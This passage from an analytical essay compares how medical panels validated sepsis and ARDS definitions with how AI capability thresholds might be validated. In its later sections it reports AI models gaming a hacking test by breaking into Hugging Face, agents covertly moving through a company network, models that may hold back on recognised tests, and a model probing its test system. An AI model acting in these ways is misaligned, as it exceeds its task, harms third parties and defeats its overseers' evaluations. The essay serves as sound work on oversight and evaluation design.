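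Under the final definition, 27 percent of patients with mild ARDS died, 32 percent with moderate and 45 percent with severe. The area under the curve was 0.577, compared with 0.536 for the 1994 definition. The published counts show how weak a prediction this is. If each patient who died is paired with each patient who survived, the patient who died had:

- a worse grade in 39.4 percent of pairs
- the same grade in 36.6 percent
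- a milder grade in 24.0 percent

area = 0.394 + (0.366 ÷ 2) = 0.577

Most of the small improvement came from splitting the more severe of the two old categories into moderate and severe grades. The new mild grade covers nearly the same patients as the milder old category.

The task force conceded that the gain would be clinically unimportant in a tool for predicting death, but said the definition was not meant to be one. This defence is reasonable, because the task force could easily have raised the area under the curve by adding age or the failure of other organs. It left them out because neither is specific to ARDS. Old age, for example, makes a patient more likely to die but isn't a sign of the disease.

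The outcome data therefore made the definition simpler, but the panel settled most of it by judgement. The panel never tested the oxygen cut-offs of 100, 200 and 300, but kept them because they made sense to clinicians and allowed comparison with older studies. It considered 150 for the severe grade but chose 100 because that might better identify candidates for treatments such as lying face down. It also didn't test whether doctors would apply the definition consistently, and they later turned out to agree only moderately.

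Balzer, Menk and colleagues (2016), in *Predictors of survival in critically ill patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome*, applied both definitions to 442 patients at a specialist unit in Berlin. On the first day, death rates did not differ significantly between the grades of either definition. Under the newer definition, the rates were 39, 44 and 53 percent. These rates imply an area under the ROC curve of about 0.55, so the grades may have predicted death nearly as well as in the panel's data, with too few patients to show it. By the third day, both definitions' grades distinguished significantly between patients who survived and those who died, which suggests that how well a definition predicts an outcome can depend on when it is applied.

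### Sepsis-3: comparing the candidates

*Dear Sepsis-3, we are sorry to say that we don't like you* (Carneiro, Póvoa and Gomes, 2017) reports that the third sepsis task force had 19 specialists and that 32 scientific societies endorsed its work. The panel first agreed on a conceptual definition of sepsis. Seymour, Liu and colleagues then searched the records of 1.3 million hospital visits in Pennsylvania for criteria that matched it.

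The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture within a set time. This gave them 148,907 cases, of whom 4 percent died. They split the cases randomly in half, developed a new score on one half and kept the other for testing.

The new score became the quick, bedside version of SOFA. The researchers compared it with the full SOFA score, the four signs from 1991 and the Logistic Organ Dysfunction System (LODS), a more complex measure of organ failure. Because patients who are old or chronically ill are more likely to die anyway, the researchers first measured how well age, sex, race and chronic illness predicted death, then how much adding each score improved the prediction.

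| Area under the curve for death in hospital | Intensive care | Elsewhere in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patient background alone | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| With the 1991 signs | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| With the quick version of SOFA | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| With SOFA | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| With LODS | 0.75 | 0.82 |

In intensive care, the organ scores clearly did better than the 1991 signs. Outside intensive care, the differences were small, although with 66,522 patients even a gap of 0.02 was statistically significant. The full SOFA score may have been at a disadvantage there, because it needs laboratory results that many of these patients lacked, and the researchers treated missing results as normal. For example, 74 percent of these patients had no blood oxygen ratio on record.

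Seymour and colleagues then tested the quick version on 706,399 cases from other hospitals, where the area ranged from 0.71 to 0.78. All but 1,186 of those cases were American. Other researchers repeated the comparison in intensive care. *Prognostic Accuracy of the SOFA Score, SIRS Criteria, and qSOFA Score* (Raith, Udy and colleagues, 2017), for example, used patients from Australia and New Zealand.

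These results gave the task force strong grounds for abandoning the 1991 signs, but did not determine what should replace them. LODS predicted death at least as well as SOFA in both settings. *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions* explains that the task force preferred SOFA because it was simpler. The quick version of SOFA predicted death better than the full score outside intensive care, but the task force made it only a prompt to consider sepsis, partly because three bedside signs are a poor measure of failure in several organs.

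The panel's cut-off was also a judgement. The researchers had fixed it at two points before the analysis, and its effect varied greatly between settings:

| Patients with at least two SOFA points | Intensive care | Elsewhere in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who died | 98% | 68% |
| Of those who survived | 90% | 33% |

In intensive care, the cut-off flagged nearly every patient who died, but also nine out of ten who survived. The area under the curve of 0.74 does not show this because it summarizes performance across the whole range of the score. The final criterion was instead a rise of two points from the patient's usual level, so that a long-standing kidney problem would not count as sepsis. The researchers tested this version only afterwards, at the task force's request, and its area in intensive care was 0.70.

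### Phoenix: data from richer and poorer hospitals

The panel that wrote the criteria for children relied less on American records. Since 2005, doctors had used a childhood version of the 1991 approach, which experts had agreed on through discussion. The Society of Critical Care Medicine convened 35 specialists from six continents to replace it. Schlapbach, Watson and colleagues (2024) published the result, the Phoenix criteria, in *International Consensus Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis and Septic Shock*.

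The panel surveyed clinicians and reviewed earlier studies, but held its final votes only after a large analysis of hospital records. For *Development and Validation of the Phoenix Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis and Septic Shock*, Sanchez-Pinto, Bennett and colleagues (2024) collected records of more than 3 million hospital visits from ten health systems in the United States, Colombia, Bangladesh, China and Kenya. They set aside three of the systems to test the criteria on hospitals whose data had not been used to develop them.

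To define sepsis in children, researchers compared ways of scoring organ failure by how well each predicted death. The best score covered breathing, circulation, blood clotting and the brain. A child with a suspected infection and at least two points on this score has sepsis. The data shortened the list of organs, much as data had removed variables from the Berlin draft. Kidney and liver failure are serious in a sick child, but they don't count towards the score.

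Of the children who met the criteria, 7.1 percent died in hospitals with more resources and 28.5 percent died in hospitals with fewer. In both settings, the death rate was more than eight times that of children with suspected infections who did not meet the criteria. A panel has to decide whether a 7 percent risk of death is high enough to call a condition life-threatening, and whether to use one cut-off for hospitals whose death rates differ fourfold.

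### Predicting death without finding the disease

Each of these panels treated death as evidence that a patient had the condition, which risks circular reasoning. The sepsis task force defined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction, then compared criteria by how well they predicted death. Patients often die because their organs fail, so a measure of organ failure had an advantage in this comparison whether or not sepsis had caused the failure.

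Centner, Schoettler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis* by following 791 patients in a German intensive care unit, including 422 who had no infection and so could not have had sepsis.

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 39% | 15% |
| Area under the curve, SOFA | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Area under the curve, 1991 signs | 0.61 | 0.62 |
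| Had at least two SOFA points | 99% | 88% |
| Had at least two of the 1991 signs | 90% | 78% |

SOFA predicted death better in patients who could not have had sepsis than in those who could. It is evidently a good measure of how ill patients are, but not of the cause. The two-point cut-off was also nearly useless for telling sepsis from a milder infection in this unit, because 366 of the 369 infected patients met it.

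The task force could reply that it never meant SOFA to detect infection. Under its rule, a patient without a suspected infection does not have sepsis, however high the score. That answers the objection when doctors know who is infected. In intensive care they often don't, and the score then does little to help them decide whether a patient needs antibiotics.

Centner and colleagues calculated that a valid sign of sepsis should have a correlation with death of 0.10 in infected patients and zero in the others, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Only the rule of two or more 1991 signs fitted that pattern, with correlations of 0.19 in infected patients and 0.01 in the others. For two or more SOFA points, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.16.

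This part of the study is less convincing because the 0.10 depends on assuming that the infected patients with at least two SOFA points in the Pennsylvania data were the ones with sepsis. The disputed criterion was therefore used to set the standard for judging it. SOFA's failure to meet the expected zero in uninfected patients is the stronger finding, because that expectation does not depend on the same assumption.

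A capability threshold could have the same flaw. If people misuse the most capable AI models most often, almost any test of general ability will predict misuse. Such a test could look valid when checked against records of misuse, even if it doesn't measure the particular skill that makes an attack possible.

### A better prediction from a looser definition

Research on COVID-19 shows how maximising only the area under the curve could mislead a panel. For *Evaluating construct validity of computable acute respiratory distress syndrome definitions*, Sathe, Xian and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that applied the Berlin criteria to hospital records, including the text of X-ray reports. They ran it on the records of 765 adults admitted to two American hospitals with COVID-19.

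For 175 of the patients, the researchers could compare the program's classifications with those of people who had reviewed the charts and X-rays, and agreement was high (kappa 0.85). The program classed six patients as having ARDS when the reviewers did not. On a second look, most of the six met the criteria, and the reviewers had missed brief periods of low oxygen. When a program is checked against human judgement, some of its apparent errors may be mistakes by the human reviewers.

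The program's classifications predicted death with an area under the curve of 0.72. The figure in the Berlin panel's own data was 0.577, but the difference does not show that the definition worked better in COVID-19, because the two studies made different comparisons. The panel compared grades of severity among people who all had ARDS, whereas Sathe and colleagues compared people who had ARDS with people who did not. In the latter study, 43 percent of those with ARDS died, compared with 8 percent of those without it.

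They then loosened the criteria one step at a time:

| Definition | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Berlin criteria | 0.72 |
| Also counts patients on high-flow oxygen | 0.74 |
| Also accepts cloudy patches in only one lung | 0.76 |
| Drops the X-ray requirement | 0.76 |
| Also allows 14 days for the condition to appear, not 7 | 0.77 |

Without the X-ray requirement, the definition predicted death slightly better than the original and identified patients a median of 2 hours after admission instead of 15. It would probably be more reliable too, since readers disagree most about the X-ray. But the X-ray is the main evidence that fluid has filled both lungs, which is central to what doctors mean by ARDS. Without it, the criteria would cover many people who are short of oxygen for other reasons. That mattered less in this study, where everyone had COVID-19, than it would on an ordinary ward.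 A panel has to decide how much of the original concept to give up for a faster and more predictive rule.

### Autopsies and expert diagnoses

Researchers can check for the disease more directly by examining the lungs of patients who died. ARDS typically causes swelling, inflammation and bleeding in the air sacs. In *Comparison of clinical criteria for the acute respiratory distress syndrome with autopsy findings*, Esteban and colleagues (2004) tested a strict version of the 1994 definition that required cloudy patches in all four quarters of the X-ray. It identified 75 percent of the patients with this damage and excluded 84 percent of those without it.

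When Ferguson and colleagues (2005) applied the ordinary criteria day by day, sensitivity rose to 84 percent but specificity fell to 51 percent, so the definition flagged about half the patients without the lung damage.

Even autopsy is not a fully trusted reference standard here. Members of the Berlin panel disagreed about whether this pattern is the only one that counts, and some would accept pneumonia if the patient met the other criteria. Autopsies also exclude everyone who recovered, so they show how a definition performs in the most severe cases.

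Sepsis leaves no agreed pattern to look for, so Lindner and colleagues checked the definitions against doctors' bedside diagnoses. Every afternoon for a year, a senior physician in their German unit recorded whether each patient had sepsis. The researchers then applied the consensus criteria to the same patients' electronic records. Over a patient's whole stay, the 1991 signs identified 69 percent of the cases the physicians had diagnosed, and SOFA identified 67 percent. Specificity was about 94 percent for both.

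The newer criteria had predicted death much better in Pennsylvania, but here they had no advantage. Both sets of criteria picked out almost the same patients because both started with the same test for suspected infection, an order for antibiotics and a culture. That step excluded 52 of the 314 patients with diagnosed sepsis, about half of the cases the SOFA version missed. The task force had put most of its effort into measuring organ failure and had not tried to redefine infection.

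The unit's death rates also show that death can be a poor guide to which patients have sepsis. Among patients whose worst diagnosis was inflammation without infection, 19.5 percent died. The rate was 5.9 percent for both sepsis and severe sepsis, though these groups were small and had only five deaths between them. Many of the patients with inflammation had come from neurosurgery, and bleeding in the brain can cause severe inflammation without infection.

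The physicians' diagnoses have limits as a standard. They came from one unit, and the physicians could not be certain that an infection had made a patient ill, so Lindner and colleagues call them working diagnoses. But they do record what experts thought at the time, which is important for training software to recognise sepsis early. If researchers instead define sepsis by SOFA and then give the software the measurements that make up SOFA, the software can do little more than reproduce the formula.

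### When treatment changes the outcome

A definition can look worse in the records because doctors acted on it. Makam and Nguyen (2016) raised this objection to the Pennsylvania study in *Clinical Criteria to Identify Patients With Sepsis*. At the time, doctors used the 1991 signs to decide which patients to treat aggressively. If the treatment saved lives, fewer patients with those signs would have died, and the signs would have seemed to predict death poorly.

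A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients with the signs would die without treatment, compared with 10 of 100 patients without them. Doctors treat only the patients with the signs and save 20 of the 30. Ten patients then die in each group, so the signs look worthless in the records, even though patients with them were three times as likely to die without treatment.

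Seymour and Angus replied for the researchers that more than half the patients had been outside the emergency department when doctors first suspected an infection, and that the hospitals had not all adopted the treatment programme. Fewer than 5 percent of patients had both the 1991 signs and evidence of poor blood flow. These facts make it unlikely that the programme explains the whole gap between 0.64 and 0.74. Faster or closer care could still explain part of the gap, because doctors may give it to anyone who looks septic, with or without a formal programme.

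They also answered the broader complaint about using death. Without a reference standard, researchers can only test whether the criteria predict something more common in sepsis, such as death. They accepted that sepsis does not cause every death they counted, so they had also compared patients who had a similar risk of dying before the infection. In intensive care, those with at least two SOFA points were 3 to 11 times as likely to die as those with fewer. For the 1991 signs, the difference was smaller, at 1 to 2 times as likely. That comparison accounts for age and chronic illness, but not for other acute causes of organ failure, which were the problem in Centner and colleagues' study.

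In a letter published alongside Makam and Nguyen's, Gerdin and Baker asked for a trial of whether patients do better when doctors use the quick version of SOFA. A score could predict perfectly which patients will die and still be useless if the prediction came too late or if doctors already knew. Seymour and Angus agreed that researchers should test the score on new patients and find out whether using it improves care.

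The effect of safeguards in AI would be harder to separate out than the effect of treatment in medicine. A company that finds a model above a capability threshold adds safeguards, and if they work, the model causes little harm. Years later, models above the threshold might have caused no more incidents than models below it. Critics could argue that the threshold had been too cautious, and defenders could argue that it had prevented harm. A count of incidents alone could not show which side was right.

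## Finding substitutes for outcome data in AI

Safeguards are one reason nobody can check AI thresholds against outcomes as the sepsis panel did. Another is that the worst disasters have not happened, and a third is that companies have released perhaps only a few dozen frontier models.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose companies release 30 models above a threshold and none contributes to a catastrophe. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 30 models, that is about 10 percent per model.

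The rule estimates how high the probability could be before a clean record became surprising. If each model had a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that 30 models in a row would cause none would be (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent. A risk of 9 percent per model would therefore be consistent with the record, even though it would give the next 30 models a 94 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

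Few people think the risk is that high, but they base that view on other evidence, such as tests of what models can do. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 models released without incident. Even then, the bound would apply only to models like those already released, and the next one will usually be more capable. Models from one company also share training methods and safeguards, so 30 releases amount to fewer than 30 independent trials. Recent releases could also still lead to harm, since someone could spend years on a weapon that a model helped to plan.

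### How safeguards hide the evidence

The better safeguards work, the harder it is to learn from attack records whether a capability threshold was right. Suppose each model below a threshold has a 1 percent chance per year of contributing to a serious attack, and each model above it has a 5 percent chance without extra safeguards. Researchers would need about 280 model-years of records in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If safeguards prevented nine-tenths of the extra risk, the 5 percent chance would fall to 1.4 percent, and researchers would need about 11,600 model-years in each group.

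Medical researchers can sometimes solve this problem by giving a treatment to a randomly chosen half of the patients. Nobody could ethically release a randomly chosen half of dangerous models without safeguards. Companies can test models with safeguards removed, but these tests only measure what a model can do, not how often people would misuse it.

Models that anyone can download show, after a delay, what happens when people have a capability without safeguards, because users can strip the safeguards out. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites estimates that GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, had about the cyber ability of Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. If a company had set a threshold at that level, it could watch what happened after GLM 5.2's release. This may understate the danger the earlier models would have posed without safeguards,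 because defenders use those months to fix the flaws that those models found.

### A warning from heart medicine

When researchers cannot wait for the outcome that matters, they measure a surrogate outcome that they can observe sooner, such as cholesterol in place of heart attacks. But even when a surrogate predicts an outcome well, improving the surrogate may not prevent the outcome.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors reasonably expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Over an average of ten months, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo (63 of 755, compared with 26 of 743).

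Extra heartbeats were a sound warning sign but a poor measure of whether the treatment worked, because the drugs could also affect survival in other ways. An AI test could fail in the same way. A high score may be a good reason to add safeguards, but if a company then trains the model to do badly on that kind of question, the score will fall whether or not the danger does. This doubt applies to Amazon's retest of its own model after the study by Gupta and colleagues.

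The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition in 1989: a surrogate should capture the treatment's whole effect on the real outcome. Few medical surrogates meet it. For AI thresholds, a workable set of conditions would be:

- The harm depends on the measured ability, and attackers have few ways around it.
- Where people can observe both, the measure and the harm rise and fall together.
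- Safeguards that lower the measure also lower the danger.
- Results arrive before the decision, and separate teams get similar ones.

### Novices in the laboratory

For biological weapons, the closest outcome researchers can ethically observe is whether novices can do similar but harmless laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial to measure this, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

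The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

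In the group with models, 5.2 percent of people completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group without. These percentages represent only 4 and 5 people, so the trial provides little information about the final step. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group.

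Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. One rule for judging this result is the floor for biology that Anterola and colleagues sketched, which would apply if there were at least a 10 percent probability that a model doubled an attacker's chance of success. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts that probability at about 13 percent for a typical task, which would trigger the rule, and 7 percent for the three core tasks, which would not.

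The forecasts for the trial were too high, which is a reason for caution when setting thresholds by expert opinion. Specialists and practised forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. A panel that relied on these forecasts would have concluded that models more than doubled a novice's chances. The researchers had also expected more successes when they planned the size of the trial, so it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

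A smaller pilot gave a more worrying result, though the evidence is weak. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with one of the five who could not. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide in its favour about one time in four. The results for two attempts are less useful because the paper reports three successes in the control group, but its description of what happened adds up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

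Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model, so that any benefit stands out. The drawback, as the larger trial shows, is that if hardly anyone in either group finishes, researchers will notice a model that makes the work easy but miss one that raises the success rate from 5 to 10 percent. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest letting people attempt each stage even if they failed the previous one, which would help by giving researchers a success rate for every stage. A threshold could then refer to those rates instead of only to the final product.

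### What written tests leave out

The same generation of models helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with as much as 13 hours to work on them. Using models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold. Novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert results.

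| Study | Participants | Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | Over 17% correct | About 5% correct |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Getting bacteria to make a protein | 3 of 5 finished first time | 1 of 5 finished first time |

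The studies used different people and tasks, so the table can't give an exact rate at which written answers turn into practical skill, but the gap between the two is large enough to matter. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the large laboratory trial, 40 percent of participants with access to models never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

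One exception in the computer study was a long virology design problem, on which novices with models did no better than those without (53 versus 58 percent). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the hardest part, which was finding it. If so, the benefit of models may come partly from helping novices find the right papers.

Companies still rely heavily on written tests. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) again rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in biology because the model had passed the company's cut-off on three of four tests. OpenAI set most of the cut-offs at a score that only one in five experts would beat. All four tests consist of written questions, although OpenAI believes that a main obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill.

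This errs on the safe side as a trigger for precautions. A low score would also be fairly reassuring, since a model that cannot explain why an experiment failed is unlikely to teach a novice to fix it. A high score is much harder to interpret. The tests do not meet the second condition for a surrogate, because the scores and the laboratory results did not rise together in 2025.

Laboratory trials are better on that condition but too slow to keep up with new models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Their participants had mostly used models from the Opus 4 generation, and the best models are now far more capable. Trials also leave out much of a real attack. In this one, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to avoid the police.

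A panel could use slow laboratory trials to calibrate written tests. If researchers ran one large trial a year and gave the same models the written tests, they would learn after several years which scores usually go with a real gain in laboratory work. Until then, the panel would be guessing where to set a cut-off on a written test.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model attempts a whole attack. The model can do this without a person carrying out any physical work, so the measured task is much closer to the harm than in a biology test. The UK AI Security Institute ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 32-step company network described earlier, and the model took over the network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally able, a gap at least that wide in Sol's favour would occur about 3 percent of the time.

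The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. It also warned that real networks are larger and more complicated, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). On a second range with more security, Sol got no further than step 21 of 23.

The way evaluators count successes can hide most of this information. On OpenAI's ranges, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds once therefore gets the same mark as one that succeeds every time, and the order of the models can depend on luck. Of the 12 scenarios that both GPT-5.5 and the August version of Sol attempted, GPT-5.5 passed 11 and Sol passed 10. An older model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had also passed the one scenario that separated them.

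Irregular, a security company, tests models on real products instead of a simulation. Sol compromised 19 of 197 targets and none of the nine hardest, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points out that each success was against a widely used system. A low score therefore doesn't mean low danger. An attacker needs only one way in, and failures on other targets lower the percentage without undoing that success.

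### Models that recognise a test

All these measures assume that a model tries as hard in a test as it would for an attacker. That may not be true. A model that recognises a test might hold back, and a failed test would then be weak evidence of safety. In the earlier example, a failed test lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 10 percent to 2.3 percent. If half the dangerous models that would have passed instead held back, 60 percent of dangerous models would fail, not 20 percent, along with 95 percent of harmless ones. The chance after a failure becomes:

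(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

The same failed test is now much less reassuring. Repeating the test would not help, because a model that holds back once will probably do so again.

One response is to make tests look like ordinary use. OpenAI takes real conversations from users who allow this, has a new model write its own version of the last reply, and counts how many of the new replies break OpenAI's rules. Real conversations contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. For Sol, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the rule on harassment.

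The company can compare such forecasts with what happens after release, which is rarely possible in AI. When it used the method to reproduce the record of GPT-5.5, the typical error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for that model because it had since changed the method. The approach works for harms that occur several times in 100,000 conversations, but a plot to build a weapon may occur once in billions.

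Test scores can also be too high, because a model may find the answers instead of solving the problem. In July 2026, this led to a real attack.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models tried to cheat on a test of their hacking ability by breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, including the answers to that test. According to Epoch AI, the models used at least three previously unknown security flaws in the two companies' systems. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the incident provides rare and useful evidence of what such models do to real targets without the usual protections.

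Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. The July 9 system card had rated Sol High in cyber but below Critical. The intrusion began two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

OpenAI had ruled out Critical mainly because Sol could not produce a complete, working attack on well-protected software. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, which are among the hardest targets available, Sol found flaws and built parts of attacks but did not finish one. When it launched Sol, OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. Hugging Face was presumably easier to break into than a browser, and Sol was working with a stronger model.

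It is debatable whether the intrusion met the Critical definition. One of its two tests is whether a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, which fits the condition about a general goal, but a panel would still have to decide whether the strategy was new and whether the target was hardened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to the unreleased model, which the July system card did not cover. The incident is therefore poor evidence that the company misjudged Sol, but it is better evidence that rating only released models leaves out the ones most likely to cause trouble first.

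The High rating indicated that the models had dangerous hacking capabilities. But OpenAI had given the same rating to three earlier models, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the rating could not distinguish this model from them. On the test range, the success rate had risen from 2 in 10 to 7 in 10, which did show a difference. Also, the misuse safeguards at the High level apply to release outside the company, and this was an internal test with safeguards reduced. A High threshold that required secure isolation for every test would have addressed the danger more directly than moving the threshold to a different capability level.

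Others had seen signs of the danger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to run on a small scale without their developers' knowledge. According to the system card, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for, though it rarely did so.

The most specific warning came from monitoring on June 27, when a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through its network. Staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The alert came two weeks before the intrusion and 12 days before the system card. Monitoring results could count as evidence for a threshold, alongside test results.

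Epoch AI argues that existing benchmarks had already shown that models could do this. That is fair about ability, but Epoch AI published the argument the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, and it is easy to pick out the tests that pointed to an incident once it has happened. A proper retrospective test would also count the models with similar scores that attacked nobody. Incidents can reveal the dangerous models that a threshold missed, but finding its false alarms requires a record of every model.

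OpenAI did not change Sol's rating afterwards. On August 6 it placed an updated version at the same level because its test results resembled those of the July version. This was consistent, but OpenAI was still basing the rating on benchmarks after the model had taken part in a real attack. OpenAI (2026) had asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour independently. Reviewers could also judge whether the models had met the threshold, which would give panels one well-documented case to learn from.

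In an earlier incident in 2025, a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the company could not have relied on its thresholds for a warning. A panel that checked a draft against this case would have seen that a criterion was missing, without having to argue about cut-offs.

### Reporting smaller harms

Two incidents are far too few for statistics, but new reporting laws may reveal more. Under California's SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027, the office will publish anonymized summaries of the reports each year.

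The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Its voluntary Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and covers serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model.

What people can learn from incident reports depends on how each rule defines a reportable incident. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably count under the European code, but it could easily fall outside California's law, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require reports of certain serious events only if they happened outside structured testing, so it would not cover the intrusion. Yet companies run their newest models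 with the fewest safeguards during tests, and warnings are likely to appear there first.

Near misses would be even more useful because there are more of them. Epoch AI mentions a case in which the UK AI Security Institute accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model tried to get into the system running the test and set off a security alert. Nobody was hurt, and neither law would clearly require a report.

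A report that could help validate a threshold would need to include more than the harm:

- the model's rating before the incident, and its scores on the relevant tests
- which safeguards were on, and whether the user got around them
- what the user could have done with other tools
- how many people were using the model, and for what

Nobody can calculate an incident rate without knowing how much a model is used. A model with ten times as many users may have more incidents even if it is safer. Companies that look for incidents would also report more of them, just as hospitals that test more patients find more disease.

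### From smaller harms to catastrophes

Even good records of smaller harms would be a surrogate for large ones, so they have to meet the same conditions as any other surrogate. Suppose regulators count 1,000 AI-assisted attacks that each cost at least $1 million. They should expect one of these to cost $1 billion or more if attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, but only about 0.04 if they become 30 times rarer. With enough cases, regulators could tell which pattern holds for attacks of up to perhaps $10 million, but they would still have to assume that it continues for more expensive attacks.

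Small crimes may be a poor guide to large attacks. Small thefts often succeed because victims are careless, while an attack on a power grid has to get past people whose job is to stop it. The most harmful attackers may also avoid small crimes that would draw attention. BP made a similar mistake in judging the safety of its refineries. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel reviewed the company's American refineries and found that managers had taken declining rates of personal injury as a sign that the plants were safe. Those rates mostly reflected falls and similar accidents, which have different causes from explosions.

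A panel that uses smaller harms as evidence about catastrophes would have to explain which steps the two share. In cyberattacks, the shared steps are often clear. Criminals and state hackers both have to find a flaw, get in and move through a network without being noticed, so a rise in successful extortion is some evidence about larger attacks. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could disable the equipment that a network controls, so a panel would need separate tests for that.

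Biology has no comparable series of small attacks to learn from. Researchers can observe only the harmless steps, in trials like Hong and colleagues', and experts have to estimate the rest. Experts overestimated how many novices would finish in that trial, but this doesn't mean they overestimate the danger of an attack, because a determined group could work for longer than eight weeks, recruit someone with experience and use a better model.

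## Revising a definition without losing its meaning

If a better laboratory trial or a real attack shows that a threshold is in the wrong place, someone has to move it. But people compare this year's cases with last year's, and the comparison fails if the definition changed in between. Medical panels have revised their definitions many times, and researchers have measured how the revisions affected the numbers.

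### Medicine's revisions

| Definition | Year | Main change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 1991 | Infection plus two of four signs | Doctors had no shared terms |
| | 2001 | A longer list of signs, same basic concept | Doctors found the four signs too unspecific |
| | 2016 | Organ failure instead of the signs | Many patients had the signs without being in danger |
| Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) | 1994 | Low oxygen and cloudy patches in both lungs | Researchers used different criteria |
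| | 2012 | Three grades and clearer wording | Doctors disagreed about timing, X-rays and ventilator settings |
| | 2024 | Includes patients on high-flow oxygen who are not on a ventilator | Doctors increasingly used this treatment, especially for COVID-19 |
| Acute kidney injury | 2004 (RIFLE) | A 50% rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, within a week, or too little urine | Researchers used dozens of definitions |
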